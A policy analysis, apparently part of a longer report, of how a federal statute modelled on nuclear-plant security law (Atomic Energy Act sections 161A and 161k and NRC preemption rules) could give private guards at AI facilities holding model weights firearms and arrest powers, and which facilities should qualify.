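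The two sides reached a compromise within weeks. On 23 July, after numerous meetings with committee staff, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2002) sent the Senate a new draft. On 25 July the committee adopted a substitute for S. 1746 offered jointly by Reid, Smith, Jeffords, Inhofe, Clinton and Lieberman. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Security Act of 2002* (2002) describes a plan that kept the private guards and added government personnel. The NRC would post a federal security coordinator at every plant, and the President would set up an antiterrorism team to help protect the plants' perimeters. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the coordinators would cost $54 million over five years and the teams $232 million.

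The committee also included the NRC's old request, with an arrest power in a new section 170D. An authorised guard could "detain or arrest", where section 161k has only "arrest". The NRC would first have had to grant an application, which the 2001 draft had not required. The committee wrote that the bill would let the NRC issue regulations to protect guards from state prosecution when they fired their weapons on duty. The sections on weapons and arrest do not mention prosecution, so a court would have had to decide how far that protection went.

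S. 1746 never became law. The last step ProPublica lists is its placement on the Senate calendar, after the committee reported it in November 2002. Four Republican committee members, including Smith and Inhofe, had already asked for changes to address the NRC's detailed comments before the full Senate voted. Supporters of federal guards tried again in 2003 with a House bill, *H.R. 2761*, which would have had the NRC hire and train a nuclear security force and set an examination for its members. That bill did not pass either, and section 161A is written for guards who work for the licensee or its contractor.

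Congress did not put federal guards at private nuclear plants, even soon after the September 11 attacks. A proposal to have federal employees guard AI data centres would face the same objections about cost and need, without a comparable attack to build support for it.

### How the arrest power disappeared

Congress finally acted in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which President Bush signed on 8 August. The new provision was a much more detailed version of the NRC's weapons request, but it left out the arrest power.

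| | NRC draft, November 2001 | Senate committee bill, November 2002 | Section 161A, August 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Inside section 161k | Section 161k for weapons, new section 170D for arrest | A new section of its own |
| Whose guards | Those of NRC licensees and their contractors | The same | The same |
| Which places | Facilities that the NRC designates, and property important to the common defence and security | The same | The same, plus radioactive material or property important to public health and safety |
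| Weapons | Whatever the NRC requires | Firearms, and other weapons, devices or ammunition that the NRC authorises | A list that runs from handguns to machine guns, with large magazines |
| Firearms laws | Names none that it would override | Names none that it would override | Overrides named federal provisions and state and local bans |
| Arrest | Federal offences, within limits like those in section 161k | Similar, with a power to detain, after an application to the NRC | None |
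| Background checks | None in the firearms section | In a separate section, for people with unescorted access | Fingerprint-based check by the Attorney General on each guard who uses the section |
| Start | Once guidelines with the Attorney General's agreement take effect | The same | Once the NRC issues guidelines with the Attorney General's approval |

Section 161A, as printed in the U.S. Code, has four parts. The first defines each type of gun by reference to the federal criminal code. The second lets the NRC authorise guards to obtain, possess, transport and use the listed weapons despite laws that would otherwise forbid it. The NRC must find that the guards need the authorisation for their official duties, are not personally barred from having guns, have completed the required training, and are protecting a designated facility or important material. The third requires the background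 checks, including one through the national system that gun dealers use. The fourth delayed the section's effect until the guidelines came out, in September 2009.

The 2001 draft would have given private guards the arrest power almost automatically, because it added them to section 161k, which already contained that power. Congress instead wrote a separate section and did not copy the arrest clause into it. Guards at private plants therefore still depend on state law to make arrests, as guards at AI companies do.

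The change seems to have come in 2003. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that the House had put reactor security provisions into its energy bill, H.R. 6, and that a Senate committee had approved another security bill, S. 1043, on 15 May. In a 29 August letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2003) called the House's firearms section "an outdated version" of its own earlier proposal and asked for the text in S. 1043 instead. The Commission wanted licensees' guards to "possess more powerful weaponry" and did not mention arrest. By November, Congressman Jim Saxton was describing an energy bill whose firearms provision closely resembled section 161A. It covered the same range of weapons, exempted guards from state laws on possession, and required training and background checks.

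That energy bill failed, but its wording was reused. In its July 2005 report, *Nuclear Security Act of 2005* (2005), the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works expected guards to use the authority in the proposed section 161A mainly on a licensee's premises or while moving radioactive material, and asked the NRC to be careful about allowing it elsewhere. The committee did not mention an arrest power, or explain why its own 2002 bill had one and this bill did not. The NRC did not explain the change in its 2003 letter either. In *Energy Bill Provides for Enhanced Security at Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (2005), issued when the President signed the law, the NRC welcomed provisions it had "long sought" and singled out those on weapons and background checks. A Congressional Research Service report from the next day, Behrens and Holt's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2005), noted that the act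 contained several provisions to strengthen reactor security.

The public record does not give a reason, so any explanation is partly a guess. The Justice Department may have objected, but Meserve had reported in 2001 that the NRC had dealt with the department's comments. A more likely reason is that the arrest power mattered less to the NRC than the guns. A reactor's guards have to keep attackers away from equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and the NRC had never required them to arrest anyone. The Senate committee had already made the power harder to get in 2002 by requiring an application.

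Only Congress could solve the weapons problem, because federal law kept machine guns from private guards, but any state could give guards the power to arrest. Texas did so in 2003, when the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1517* gave guards at commercial nuclear plants the powers of arrest, search and seizure while on duty at the site, without making them peace officers. The guards had to have trained under a security plan approved by the NRC. A guard at a Texas reactor can therefore have powers that a guard at a Texas data centre lacks, although both work for private companies. The legislature could extend the same powers to guards at weight-holding facilities without waiting for Congress, but it would need some way to decide which guards had enough training, since AI has no equivalent of the NRC.

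### The closer model for AI sites

A federal statute for private AI sites would look more like section 161A than section 161k. The buildings and the weights mostly belong to companies, so there is usually no federal property to guard and often no federal contract. Section 161A relies on a regulator instead. The NRC already licenses the company, designates the facility, and can withhold the weapons if the guards lack the training. Congress could keep the rest of that arrangement, including the background checks and the Attorney General's approval, but it would need a substitute for the licence.

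An AI statute would also have to restore the arrest power. At a reactor the worst outcome is a successful armed attack, so it made some sense for Congress to deal with guns and leave arrests to the states. At most AI sites, guards need the authority to stop an insider more than they need machine guns. The NRC's 2001 draft is useful because it applied section 161k's arrest rule to guards at private sites that a federal agency had designated. The draft tied the power to federal laws that applied to those sites, so an AI statute could use the same wording only if Congress also decided which federal crimes protect sites that store model weights.

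## Which AI facilities should qualify, and what should bring them under the statute?

A statute for private AI sites cannot use an NRC licence to decide which buildings qualify, so it needs another test. A test that is too narrow could let thieves target copies of the weights at sites it leaves out, while one that is too wide would give guards rifles and arrest powers at buildings that hold no weights.

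### How a nuclear site qualifies

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorization for use of enhanced weapons and preemption of firearms laws*, the NRC first designates the classes of facility that may have the special powers. The four classes are power reactors, sites with large amounts of weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, stores for spent fuel, and shipments of spent fuel. A company with a licence in one of these classes can then apply for its own site. It has to explain why its guards need the weapons and how it will check their backgrounds. A company that doesn't apply keeps its ordinary guards and weapons.

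A company can ask for either of two levels of permission. The lower exempts its guards from firearms laws that would bar them from having certain guns and magazines. The higher also covers machine guns, short-barreled shotguns and short-barreled rifles. To get the higher level, the company must also submit security and training plans for the site and an assessment of the danger the weapons pose to people and property outside the site boundary.

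For weapons material, a site qualifies only if it has permission to hold at least a "formula quantity", which is five kilograms of the isotope U-235 in highly enriched uranium or two kilograms of plutonium. The material must also give off no more than one gray of radiation an hour at a distance of one metre, ignoring any shielding. More radioactive material is usually considered partly self-protecting, because a few grays can kill and a thief who handled it would soon be too ill to use it. The same reasoning could apply to encrypted weights, which a thief could not use without the key.

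AI has no equivalent of the licence. On 8 November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) described an industry "largely entrusted to police itself" and contrasted it with carmakers, whose vehicles the government crash-tests. Keith's *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (2026) reported that experts at a Washington panel on 1 December were still discussing safeguards as a job for the next Congress. A House bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, listed in PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925* (2026), went to two committees in July. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

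### A new licence

Congress could create the missing licence. A regulator would decide which companies may have frontier models, and a licensed company could apply for permission to arm its guards, as a reactor owner does.

This trigger's coverage would depend on what the licence permits. A licence to develop frontier models would cover the company that trains a model but could miss a cloud provider that stores a copy for it. A licence to possess the weights, modelled on the NRC's licences for plutonium, would cover both. It would also cover a university or bank that runs a copy on its own machines, which makes sense because a thief could steal the weights from there too.

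A licence would give the government the most control. A regulator could refuse to renew it if a company's guards were badly trained or too quick to shoot. But Congress would first have to decide whether companies need permission to build or hold AI models at all, which is far more contentious than who may carry a rifle. Licensing would also need a regulator. The Commerce Department division that assesses AI models gets $10 million a year, and the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

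### Designation, with or without an application

An agency can designate sites without licensing anyone. A current example before Congress is the U.S. Senate's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), S. 4380, which Senator Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) introduced on 22 April. The bill would let private owners of important sites, and their guards, act against drones, which only federal agencies and trained state and local police may do now.

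The Secretary of Homeland Security would designate "high-risk" critical infrastructure sites after consulting the Secretary of Energy. The list would have to include nuclear power stations, key substations, transformer stations and the control centres of the main power grid, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could add other sites. Certified guards at a designated site could disable a drone that posed a credible threat, despite the federal laws against damaging aircraft and interfering with their signals.

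The bill puts conditions on the guards and their equipment instead of requiring a licence. Homeland Security would have to train and certify each guard, and guards could use only technology from an approved federal list. The bill would protect the owner from civil and criminal liability except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The power would end on 30 September 2031 unless Congress renewed it.

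AI sites are not on the minimum list, but Cotton said in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers* that AI data centres "could potentially qualify" if Homeland Security designated them. He said their heavy electricity use and their importance to the economy or national security could justify designation. But electricity use is a poor guide to where the weights are, because a large data centre that stores films and has no frontier model uses far more power than a small server room with a complete copy of one.

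The objections to the bill would apply equally to a law on armed guards. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it would privatise "a sovereign enforcement power" and hand it to companies with little public accountability. She also objected that taxpayers would subsidise security for some of the richest companies in the country, since the bill authorises $250 million in grants. Cotton replied that guards could act only against a credible threat. That limits their use of the power but does not address her objection to giving it to companies.

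Matt Van Epps, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced an identical bill in the House. His office's statement, *Rep. Van Epps Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Critical Infrastructure from Drone Threats*, puts health care, agriculture, energy, transport, manufacturing and the defence industry "on the front lines". Those sectors contain a very large number of potential sites. The Senate bill was referred to committee on the day Cotton introduced it, the last action listed in wtfvote.us' tracker, *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026).

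Combining designation with the NRC's application stage would work better for AI. The agency would designate a class, such as buildings with usable copies of frontier weights, and a company would apply for each site. The agency could then see the floor plan, security plan and training records before anyone received a rifle. It could also publish the class but keep the approved addresses confidential, because attackers could use a public list to find targets.

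The weakness of voluntary application is that a careless developer would stay outside the system while a careful one took on the cost. Congress could require the most sensitive sites to apply, but compulsory approval would in effect be a licence.

### Critical-infrastructure status

The statute could instead give the powers to any site that the government counts as critical infrastructure. Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The President decides which parts of the economy form critical-infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them.

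Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called on the President to change that in August 2026. In ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, the policy analyst Jessica Maksimov applies four tests proposed by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps protect critical infrastructure:

- The sector's assets and systems provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
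- Disruption would have debilitating effects.
- Existing rules do not manage the risks adequately.
- The sector would benefit from the coordination that the status brings.

Maksimov argues that AI passes all four. Government departments, the armed forces, banks and power companies increasingly depend on AI. Much of it runs on a few models from a handful of companies, so a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. She also argues that AI faces threats that other sectors do not, including stolen weights and poisoned training data. Companies protect themselves, but they cannot coordinate the defence of whole industries against a foreign state.

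The government has refused similar requests. In 2024 the Biden administration declined to make space systems or the bioeconomy (biology-based industries such as biotechnology) into new sectors. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough. Maksimov replies that space already had regulators, while AI has none equal to its risks. Her reply is fair on regulation but does not fully answer the officials' point about space, because her own evidence for AI's importance is that so many other sectors use it.

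Critical-infrastructure status would bring a lead federal agency, duties to report cyber incidents, shared intelligence and work on security standards. Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the proposal would give CISA the lead role. ARI also wants Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force that would audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres and develop enforceable standards. It does not recommend arming guards or letting them make arrests. Reactors already belong to a critical-infrastructure sector, but Congress still had to pass section 161A to get their guards heavier weapons.

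The status has two faults as a trigger for armed guards. First, it is much too broad, because ARI's definition of the AI sector includes chip design, chip factories, delivery platforms and even the power lines built for data centres. A chip factory may deserve protection, but nobody can steal a model's weights from it. Second, the legal test is based on the harm that would follow if a system stopped working, whereas a thief who copies weights leaves the model running. A building that holds the only copy of an unreleased model might therefore fail the test, while a data centre that serves hospitals could pass easily.

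Critics also worry about what else the status would allow. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026), published on 20 November in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, reported that AI industry groups had been pushing for the status for months. Boguslaw wrote that the status would make it easier for companies and federal law enforcement to exchange information about American citizens, and his sources said it would largely serve to increase surveillance of individual critics of AI. The magazine also pointed to a security job at Anthropic that involves tracking "activism" along with terrorism, crime and hostile states.

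The job advertisement is evidence that one company already wants to watch activists, even without a federal designation. ARI's intelligence proposals would have the government share assessments of risks to the sector with companies. ARI describes those risks mainly in terms of foreign adversaries, and the proposals do not mention critics or protesters. But an agency that shares information about threats has to decide what counts as a threat, and the legal definition of critical infrastructure does not help it tell a saboteur from someone organising a march.

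The worry becomes more serious if critical infrastructure status also arms the guards. Opposition to AI data centres is widespread, and only 33 percent of Americans supported their rapid development in a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation. One decision by the President would then give a company files on local opponents, a channel to the FBI and guards with federal powers. Congress can avoid this by separating the two matters. The President could name AI as critical infrastructure for sharing warnings about cyberattacks, and a statute could arm guards only at sites that pass a much narrower test.

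### A government contract

Congress could copy section 161k instead and cover sites that do contract work for the government. The contracting agency would decide which sites qualify, and it could write the guards' training, weapons and supervision into the contract. This would be the smallest step from existing law, because guards at DOE sites already get their powers this way.

A contract covers a particular piece of work, so a statute triggered by contracts could leave identical copies of the weights elsewhere without armed guards. Suppose the Department of Defense pays a developer to run a model in a separate hall, and the developer runs the same model for ordinary customers in 29 others. The contract would bring armed guards to only one of the 30 halls, and a thief could target the same weights in any of the others.

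A loosely written contract trigger would also cover too many facilities. ARI reported that AI-related federal contracts had reached $675 million by August 2023, and many suppliers of AI services have no frontier weights of their own. Selling an agency a chatbot subscription should not entitle a company to armed guards with federal powers. Congress could limit the trigger to contracts whose work uses weights stored at the site, but that would still leave out developers with no federal customers, and the guards would lose their powers when the contract ended.

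### A numerical threshold

A numerical threshold in the statute would leave less to officials' judgment. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, treats a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The law does not license them or give their guards any powers.

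The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft U.S. House bill by Representative Ted Lieu of California, would require certain companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. It sets both of its thresholds in dollars. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. The text of 13 July 2026 has no bill number, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it.

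The two measures of computing can lead to different results. Suppose a chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second on average and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 56 million chip-hours and cost $111 million, putting it at California's threshold and just above Lieu's. If the rental price fell to $1.50, the same run would cost $83 million and drop below Lieu's threshold, although the model would be just as worth stealing. A threshold based on operations avoids this problem, but somebody would have to revise it because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing.

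The revenue thresholds spare small firms the cost of compliance, which makes sense in laws about companies but less sense in deciding which facilities need armed guards. A start-up with no sales could spend $300 million on training a model, and its weights would need as much protection as anyone's. Lieu's draft also exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes, so a university with a full copy of the weights would fall outside it. Yet it covers companies that operate a product which "incorporates" a qualifying system, if they earn enough from it. A software company could meet that definition by sending its customers' questions to another firm's model, without ever having the weights.

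Congress could also base the threshold on how dangerous a model is. Under SB 53, large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but each company writes its own. A company could set its threshold low to get armed guards or high to avoid scrutiny, so under a federal arming statute an agency would have to make the decision. ARI suggests that CISA and NIST classify AI systems by capability, use and potential impact, and the statute could use such a classification.

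Representative Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, has drafted wording that such an agency could use. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 18 June 2026) would let AI companies cooperate on security risks without breaking antitrust law. These risks include AI that could substantially help someone develop chemical, biological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons. They also include the unauthorised "extraction or copying of model weights", if this benefits China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or creates a substantial risk of such harms.

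Latta's list of dangers would work well in a definition of covered weights. The condition about foreign countries would not work well, because a guard who finds someone carrying out a drive cannot know who is paying that person. Latta offered the amendment for the annual defence bill, H.R. 8800. The House Rules Committee allowed votes only on amendments it had selected, and it is unclear whether Latta's text became part of the bill.

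### Testing the triggers on four sites

A hypothetical developer uses four kinds of building. Its engineers work in an office and log in to weights stored elsewhere. It trains its models on a campus it owns. It leases one hall in a shared data centre, and it runs finished models for users at 30 sites, most of which belong to cloud providers. The table shows how each trigger would apply to these buildings, and adds a test of whether a building has a usable copy of the weights.

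| Trigger | Who decides | Office | Training campus | Leased hall | Sites that serve users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to possess weights | A regulator | Only if it has a copy | Yes | Yes, but landlord or tenant could be the licensee | Yes, all 30 |
| Designation and application | An agency, after the company applies | Possible | Yes | Possible, if the landlord agrees | The agency can choose |
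| Critical-infrastructure status | The President | Probably | Yes | Yes, perhaps with the whole building | Yes, all 30 |
| Government contract | The contracting agency | Only for government work | Only for government work | Only for government work | Only those used for government work |
| Threshold for the company | Congress, with agency updates | Yes, even a sales office | Yes | Unclear, as the landlord is a different company | Unclear at cloud providers' sites |
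| Usable copy | An agency, after inspection | Only if staff can make a copy there | Yes, once training produces a model worth stealing | Yes, but only the hall | Only where a thief could run or extract the model |

The campus is the easiest case, and nearly every trigger covers it. The main problem is timing. If a run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes 100 days at a steady pace, the model crosses California's threshold on day 20. Recruiting and training guards takes time, so the company needs approval before the run starts. SB 53 handles a similar problem by covering developers who intend to use enough computing power to cross the threshold, and an arming statute could do the same. The approval should end if the company cancels the run or moves all its weights elsewhere.

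A threshold that applied to the whole company would treat the sales team's building like the campus. If the statute instead covered only buildings that contain a copy of the weights, an office might not qualify until an engineer downloaded them to a drive at her desk, and the guards' powers would begin halfway through the theft. The statute could instead cover company premises where staff can export a usable copy. A developer whose office computers could send instructions to the model but not download it would then not need armed guards at the office. Staff homes should stay outside the definition even if engineers work remotely, because people don't want federal guards in their homes.

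When a developer leases a hall in a shared building, it is unclear whose guards should have the federal powers. The landlord's guards watch the entrance and corridors, while the developer controls only its own hall. The NRC's rule is written for a site with a single company in charge. Machine guns must be registered in the licensee's name, and a contractor's guards who take them off the site must work under one of the licensee's own employees. If the statute covered the whole shared building, a bank's technician who walks past the developer's door every day, perhaps without knowing what is behind it, would be subject to the federal powers of guards who work for another tenant.

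The simplest solution is to limit the guards' powers to the hall and the route that the developer's equipment takes in and out, and to require the landlord to sign the application. The agency could also require the NRC's assessment of danger to neighbouring people and property. After that assessment, guards in a building full of other companies' staff might well get arrest powers but no rifles.

A broad trigger becomes expensive because it covers the serving sites. Staffing one armed post day and night takes 168 hours a week, which requires 4.2 guards working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for leave and training. A developer with ten posts at each of 30 serving sites would need 1,500 guards, compared with 100 for two training campuses with ten posts each. Most of the extra guards would work at ordinary commercial data centres, near other companies' staff, where the case for rifles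 is weak for the reasons given earlier.

Excluding every serving site would also be a mistake, because a thief can run a copy of the weights taken from any of them. The statute should distinguish sites where the weights are easy to take from sites where they are well protected.

### What counts as a usable copy?

The NRC uses a radiation limit to distinguish materials by how easily a thief could use them, and a statute on weights could use encryption the same way. An agency could ask whether someone who took everything in the building or tampered with its machines could end up with a working model.

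A training campus would qualify because its machines need the weights in usable form and its staff can access them, but a backup site with encrypted drives and no keys would not, regardless of how many frontier models it stored.

A site that serves a model to users might or might not qualify, depending on its hardware. Ordinary machines decrypt the weights to answer questions, so a planted device of the kind RAND warned about could steal them. Some processors can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, which makes such theft much harder. If an agency had tested that protection and found that it worked, the site could do without heavily armed guards. A developer could then choose between better encryption and more guards, and many would probably find encryption cheaper.

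The definition of the weights needs as much care as the definition of the building. It should include these points:

- The model took more than a set number of operations to train, or an agency has found it dangerous on grounds listed in the statute.
- The developer has not released the weights to the public. Once anyone can download a model, guarding the original achieves nothing.
- Compressed and adapted versions count. Otherwise a company could shrink the file slightly and leave the statute.
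- Enough of the file is present to run the model. Developers often split a large model across many machines, so a single machine may not have a usable copy even though the hall does.
- The copy is not encrypted, or someone at the site could obtain the key.

The statute would need a separate clause for model weights shipped on drives, because a courier with an unencrypted drive could be carrying the whole model. The NRC likewise treats shipments of spent fuel as a separate class. Congress could arm the couriers, but it would be much simpler to require that the drives be encrypted and the keys sent by another route.

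Radioactive material loses its strength at a known rate, usually over years, but a leaked key can make an encrypted copy usable in a second. An exemption for encryption should therefore depend on regular tests and require the company to report a lost key immediately. The agency would also need a plan for guarding the site in the days after a loss, when encryption no longer protects it and the guards have not yet qualified for weapons beyond those they carry under state law.

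## How could a federal statute override firearms laws?

Federal approval of a site would not by itself let its guards carry rifles. In Texas, a guard with a rifle would still break the state's licensing rules unless he was a serving or retired peace officer. In California, he could violate the state's ban on assault weapons. Congress dealt with this problem at private reactors by passing section 161A, which lets the NRC exempt particular guards from a list of gun laws. When federal law displaces state or local law this way, lawyers call it preemption.

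### What section 161A overrides

The main sentence of section 161A, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, opens with "Notwithstanding" and lists seven federal provisions by number only. "Notwithstanding" means that the rest of the sentence applies even where those provisions would forbid what it allows. The table explains each provision and whether guards with ordinary handguns and rifles would need it set aside.

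| Provision | What it forbids | Needed for ordinary guns? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 922(a)(4) | Anyone without a federal gun licence moving machine guns, short-barreled rifles or shotguns, or devices such as grenades across state lines without the Attorney General's authorisation | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 922(a)(5) | Anyone without a federal gun licence giving or selling a gun to an unlicensed person who lives in another state | Possibly, if a guard lives across the state line |
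| 18 U.S.C. 922(b)(2) | Licensed dealers selling a gun to someone whose purchase or possession of it would break state or local law | Yes |
| 18 U.S.C. 922(b)(4) | Licensed dealers selling machine guns and the other weapons in the first row without the Attorney General's authorisation | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 922(o) | Private possession or transfer of machine guns, except those lawfully owned before 19 May 1986 | No |
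| 18 U.S.C. 925(d)(3) | Importing guns that are not suitable for sport, and most military surplus | Only for imported models |
| 26 U.S.C. 5844 | Importing machine guns and similar weapons, except for government use, research and a few other purposes | No |

Section 922(b)(2) matters even for an ordinary rifle. If Congress set aside a state's rifle ban but left this provision unchanged, a dealer might still fear prosecution for selling rifles to the site.

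The sentence then lets the NRC set aside any state or local law or regulation that prohibits the "transfer, receipt, possession, transportation, importation, or use" of the listed items. The list covers handguns, rifles, shotguns, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, machine guns, semi-automatic assault weapons, ammunition for all of them, and large-capacity magazines. The word "use" might also let the NRC set aside state laws on shootings, which would go much further than letting a guard own a rifle.

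Section 161A borrows most of its definitions from federal gun law but does not define assault weapons or large-capacity magazines. The federal definitions had expired with the assault weapons ban in September 2004, and each state has its own. An AI statute could avoid the need for these definitions by covering all semi-automatic rifles and magazines of any size.

All of these laws apply until the NRC authorises a particular company's guards. One condition of authorisation is that the weapons are for use "in carrying out the duties of the Commission". This wording is odd for private guards, who work for their employer, so an AI statute should refer to protecting the site instead.

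Laws that bar certain people from having guns stay in force under section 161A. If state law forbids someone with a particular conviction to own a gun, the NRC cannot arm him. Section 161A distinguishes laws about the weapon from laws about the person, but some state laws, such as the Texas rule on rifles, could be either. A company would argue that the Texas rule prohibits the use of a rifle, so section 161A overrides it. The state could reply that the rule bars a category of people, namely guards who have never been peace officers. The company probably has the better argument, because section 161A pairs its exception for laws about the person with background checks, which look for things like convictions. A statute for AI sites should settle the point by listing state rules on the weapons guards may carry among the laws it overrides.

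It is also unclear whether a federal statute would override state licensing laws, which don't ban guns but do forbid a guard to carry one without a permit or a training course. The NRC's *Preemption Authority, Enhanced Weapons Authority, and Firearms Background Checks* (2022), a guide for applicants, allows a company to argue that permit or registration requirements substantially burden its protection plan, but the NRC's staff thought they usually would not. If the agency for AI sites took the same view, a developer with guards in Texas and California would still have to license them under two systems. Congress would have to override state licensing expressly if it wanted a single standard.

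Some federal limits also remain. According to the guide, companies still cannot have weapons above .50 calibre, restricted armour-piercing ammunition, grenades or missiles. The federal law on guns near schools also stays in force. It exempts people with a state licence to carry a gun, as long as the state checks them first. A courier carrying unencrypted weights on a drive could therefore commit a crime by going past a school with a loaded pistol if the courier had only federal permission to carry it. Congress should add the school law to the list if it arms couriers.

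### Two levels of permission

The NRC based the two levels of permission in its rules on this sentence. The lower level is "stand-alone preemption authority". The higher level, "combined preemption authority and enhanced weapons authority", adds machine guns and the short-barreled guns, which the NRC calls enhanced weapons. A company can apply for the combined authority from the start or get the stand-alone kind first, but it cannot have enhanced weapons without preemption.

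The guide explains the difference with eight hypothetical companies. Licensee A's guards already have semi-automatic assault weapons when the state bans them, so it needs stand-alone preemption to keep them. Licensee B has the same weapons in a state that allows them, so it has no reason to apply. Licensee D's state also allows those weapons, but the company wants machine guns, which both federal and state law forbid, so it needs the combined permission. Licensee G has only shotguns and pistols, but it needs stand-alone preemption to replace old pistols because its state limits how many a buyer can purchase in a month.

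The usefulness of preemption therefore depends on which laws it overrides. A developer in a state with few gun laws might never need it, but one whose state changes its law after the campus opens could need it urgently.

A company with the combined permission must still follow the federal rules on machine guns that section 161A does not set aside. It gives the seller a copy of the NRC's approval, and the seller applies to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that registers such weapons. The ATF must approve the transfer before the gun changes hands. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to count its enhanced weapons every month and check every serial number once a year. If a gun is missing and the company cannot explain why within 24 hours, it must treat the gun as lost or stolen and notify the NRC and the local police. The company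 must also apply to the ATF for permission to take the weapons to another state.

### Why the rules took 17 years

Section 161A became law in August 2005, but its guidelines did not appear until 11 September 2009. The NRC (2023) published the full rule in March 2023 and gave plants until January 2024 to comply.

The need for two approvals caused the first delay. In October 2006 the NRC proposed the firearms provisions as part of a larger rule on reactor security. By April 2008 neither the commissioners nor the Attorney General had approved the guidelines, according to the NRC's *History of the Enhanced Weapons Rulemaking*. The staff recommended separating the firearms provisions, and the NRC published the rest of the rule in March 2009.

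The 2009 guidelines required background checks on armed guards at every plant in an eligible class, including plants that did not want the new powers. The NRC staff later decided that this added cost without serving a security purpose. The commissioners ordered a change in November 2012, but it needed the Attorney General's approval again, and the revised guidelines appeared 19 months later. The NRC's *Revision of Guidelines on Use of Firearms by Security Personnel* (2019) made a smaller change, removing a 45-day deadline for guards to appeal against a failed check. The Attorney General approved it five months after the commissioners did.

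The NRC also kept the firearms rule in a package with new requirements for reporting security incidents. The package covered cyber incident reporting until December 2013, when the NRC moved that part to a separate rule. The NRC published proposals for comment in 2011, 2013 and 2015. It received only 18 sets of comments, and most supported the rule, so public opposition does not explain the delay.

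The last eight years are harder to explain. For the period after 2015, the NRC's chronology lists the small change to the guidelines in 2019 and a public meeting that May about the final text, but it gives no reason why nearly four more years passed.

Meanwhile, according to an NRC staff paper, three reactor licensees had applied for preemption, as had a fuel facility that also wanted enhanced weapons. The staff could not act on the applications until the commissioners decided which classes of facility were eligible. In 2012 Commissioner Svinicki rejected the staff's proposed classes because she found that the analysis did not justify them (Svinicki 2012, *Commissioner Svinicki's Comments on SECY-12-0027*). But the final rule was still uncertain after several years of work, so she wanted the NRC to go ahead and recognise "certain facilities". In June 2013 the commissioners issued an order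 that let ten named licensees at eight sites apply for stand-alone preemption.

### The plants in New York and California

The NRC granted preemption to six of the eight eligible sites in orders dated 5 January 2016 and announced the next day (NRC, 2016). The six were four nuclear plants in New York (Indian Point, James A. FitzPatrick, Nine Mile Point and R.E. Ginna) and two in California (San Onofre and Diablo Canyon), along with their stores of spent fuel. Larson, in *NRC Trumps Local Authorities, Authorizes Weapons for Nuclear Plant Security*, noted that the announcement omitted the other two, the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland and a Babcock & Wilcox fuel factory in Virginia. The NRC's later count of seven approved sites suggests that the factory got its permission separately, in September 2015, and that Calvert Cliffs withdrew.

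In New York, the obstacle was the Secure Ammunition and Firearms Enforcement Act, or SAFE Act, which the governor signed on 15 January 2013. The NRC's *Staff Technical Evaluation* of Nine Mile Point shows how the agency tested the need for preemption. The plant's guards already had handguns, semi-automatic assault rifles and large magazines, and its operator was not asking for anything new. The staff compared these weapons and magazines with the plant's approved security plan and with the attackers described in the design basis threat. They found that the need for preemption was established because the guards needed these weapons to match the attackers and New York law banned weapons and magazines of these types.

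The operator had applied in August 2013, so it waited nearly two and a half years for permission to keep the guns its guards already had. Indian Point's request went back further, as its application cited letters from as early as April 2011, almost two years before the SAFE Act, according to the NRC's *In the Matter of Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc* (2016).

In California the obvious obstacles were the state's bans on assault weapons and large magazines. The assault weapons ban, passed in 1989, makes it illegal to possess such a weapon without a state permit. A federal court's *Order Granting Defendants MSJ Denying Plaintiffs MSJ* (2024) describes two definitions in the law, one that lists makes and models and another, added in 1999, based on a gun's features. Since 2000, state law had also stopped most people from acquiring magazines that hold more than ten rounds, but in January 2016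 they could still keep those they had bought earlier. A plant might therefore have kept its old magazines but struggled to replace them. Later that year the state passed a ban on possession too. Graber (2022), a federal appeals judge, explained in an opinion on gun owners' challenge to that ban that it has exceptions for police officers, guards of armoured vehicles and holders of special weapons permits.

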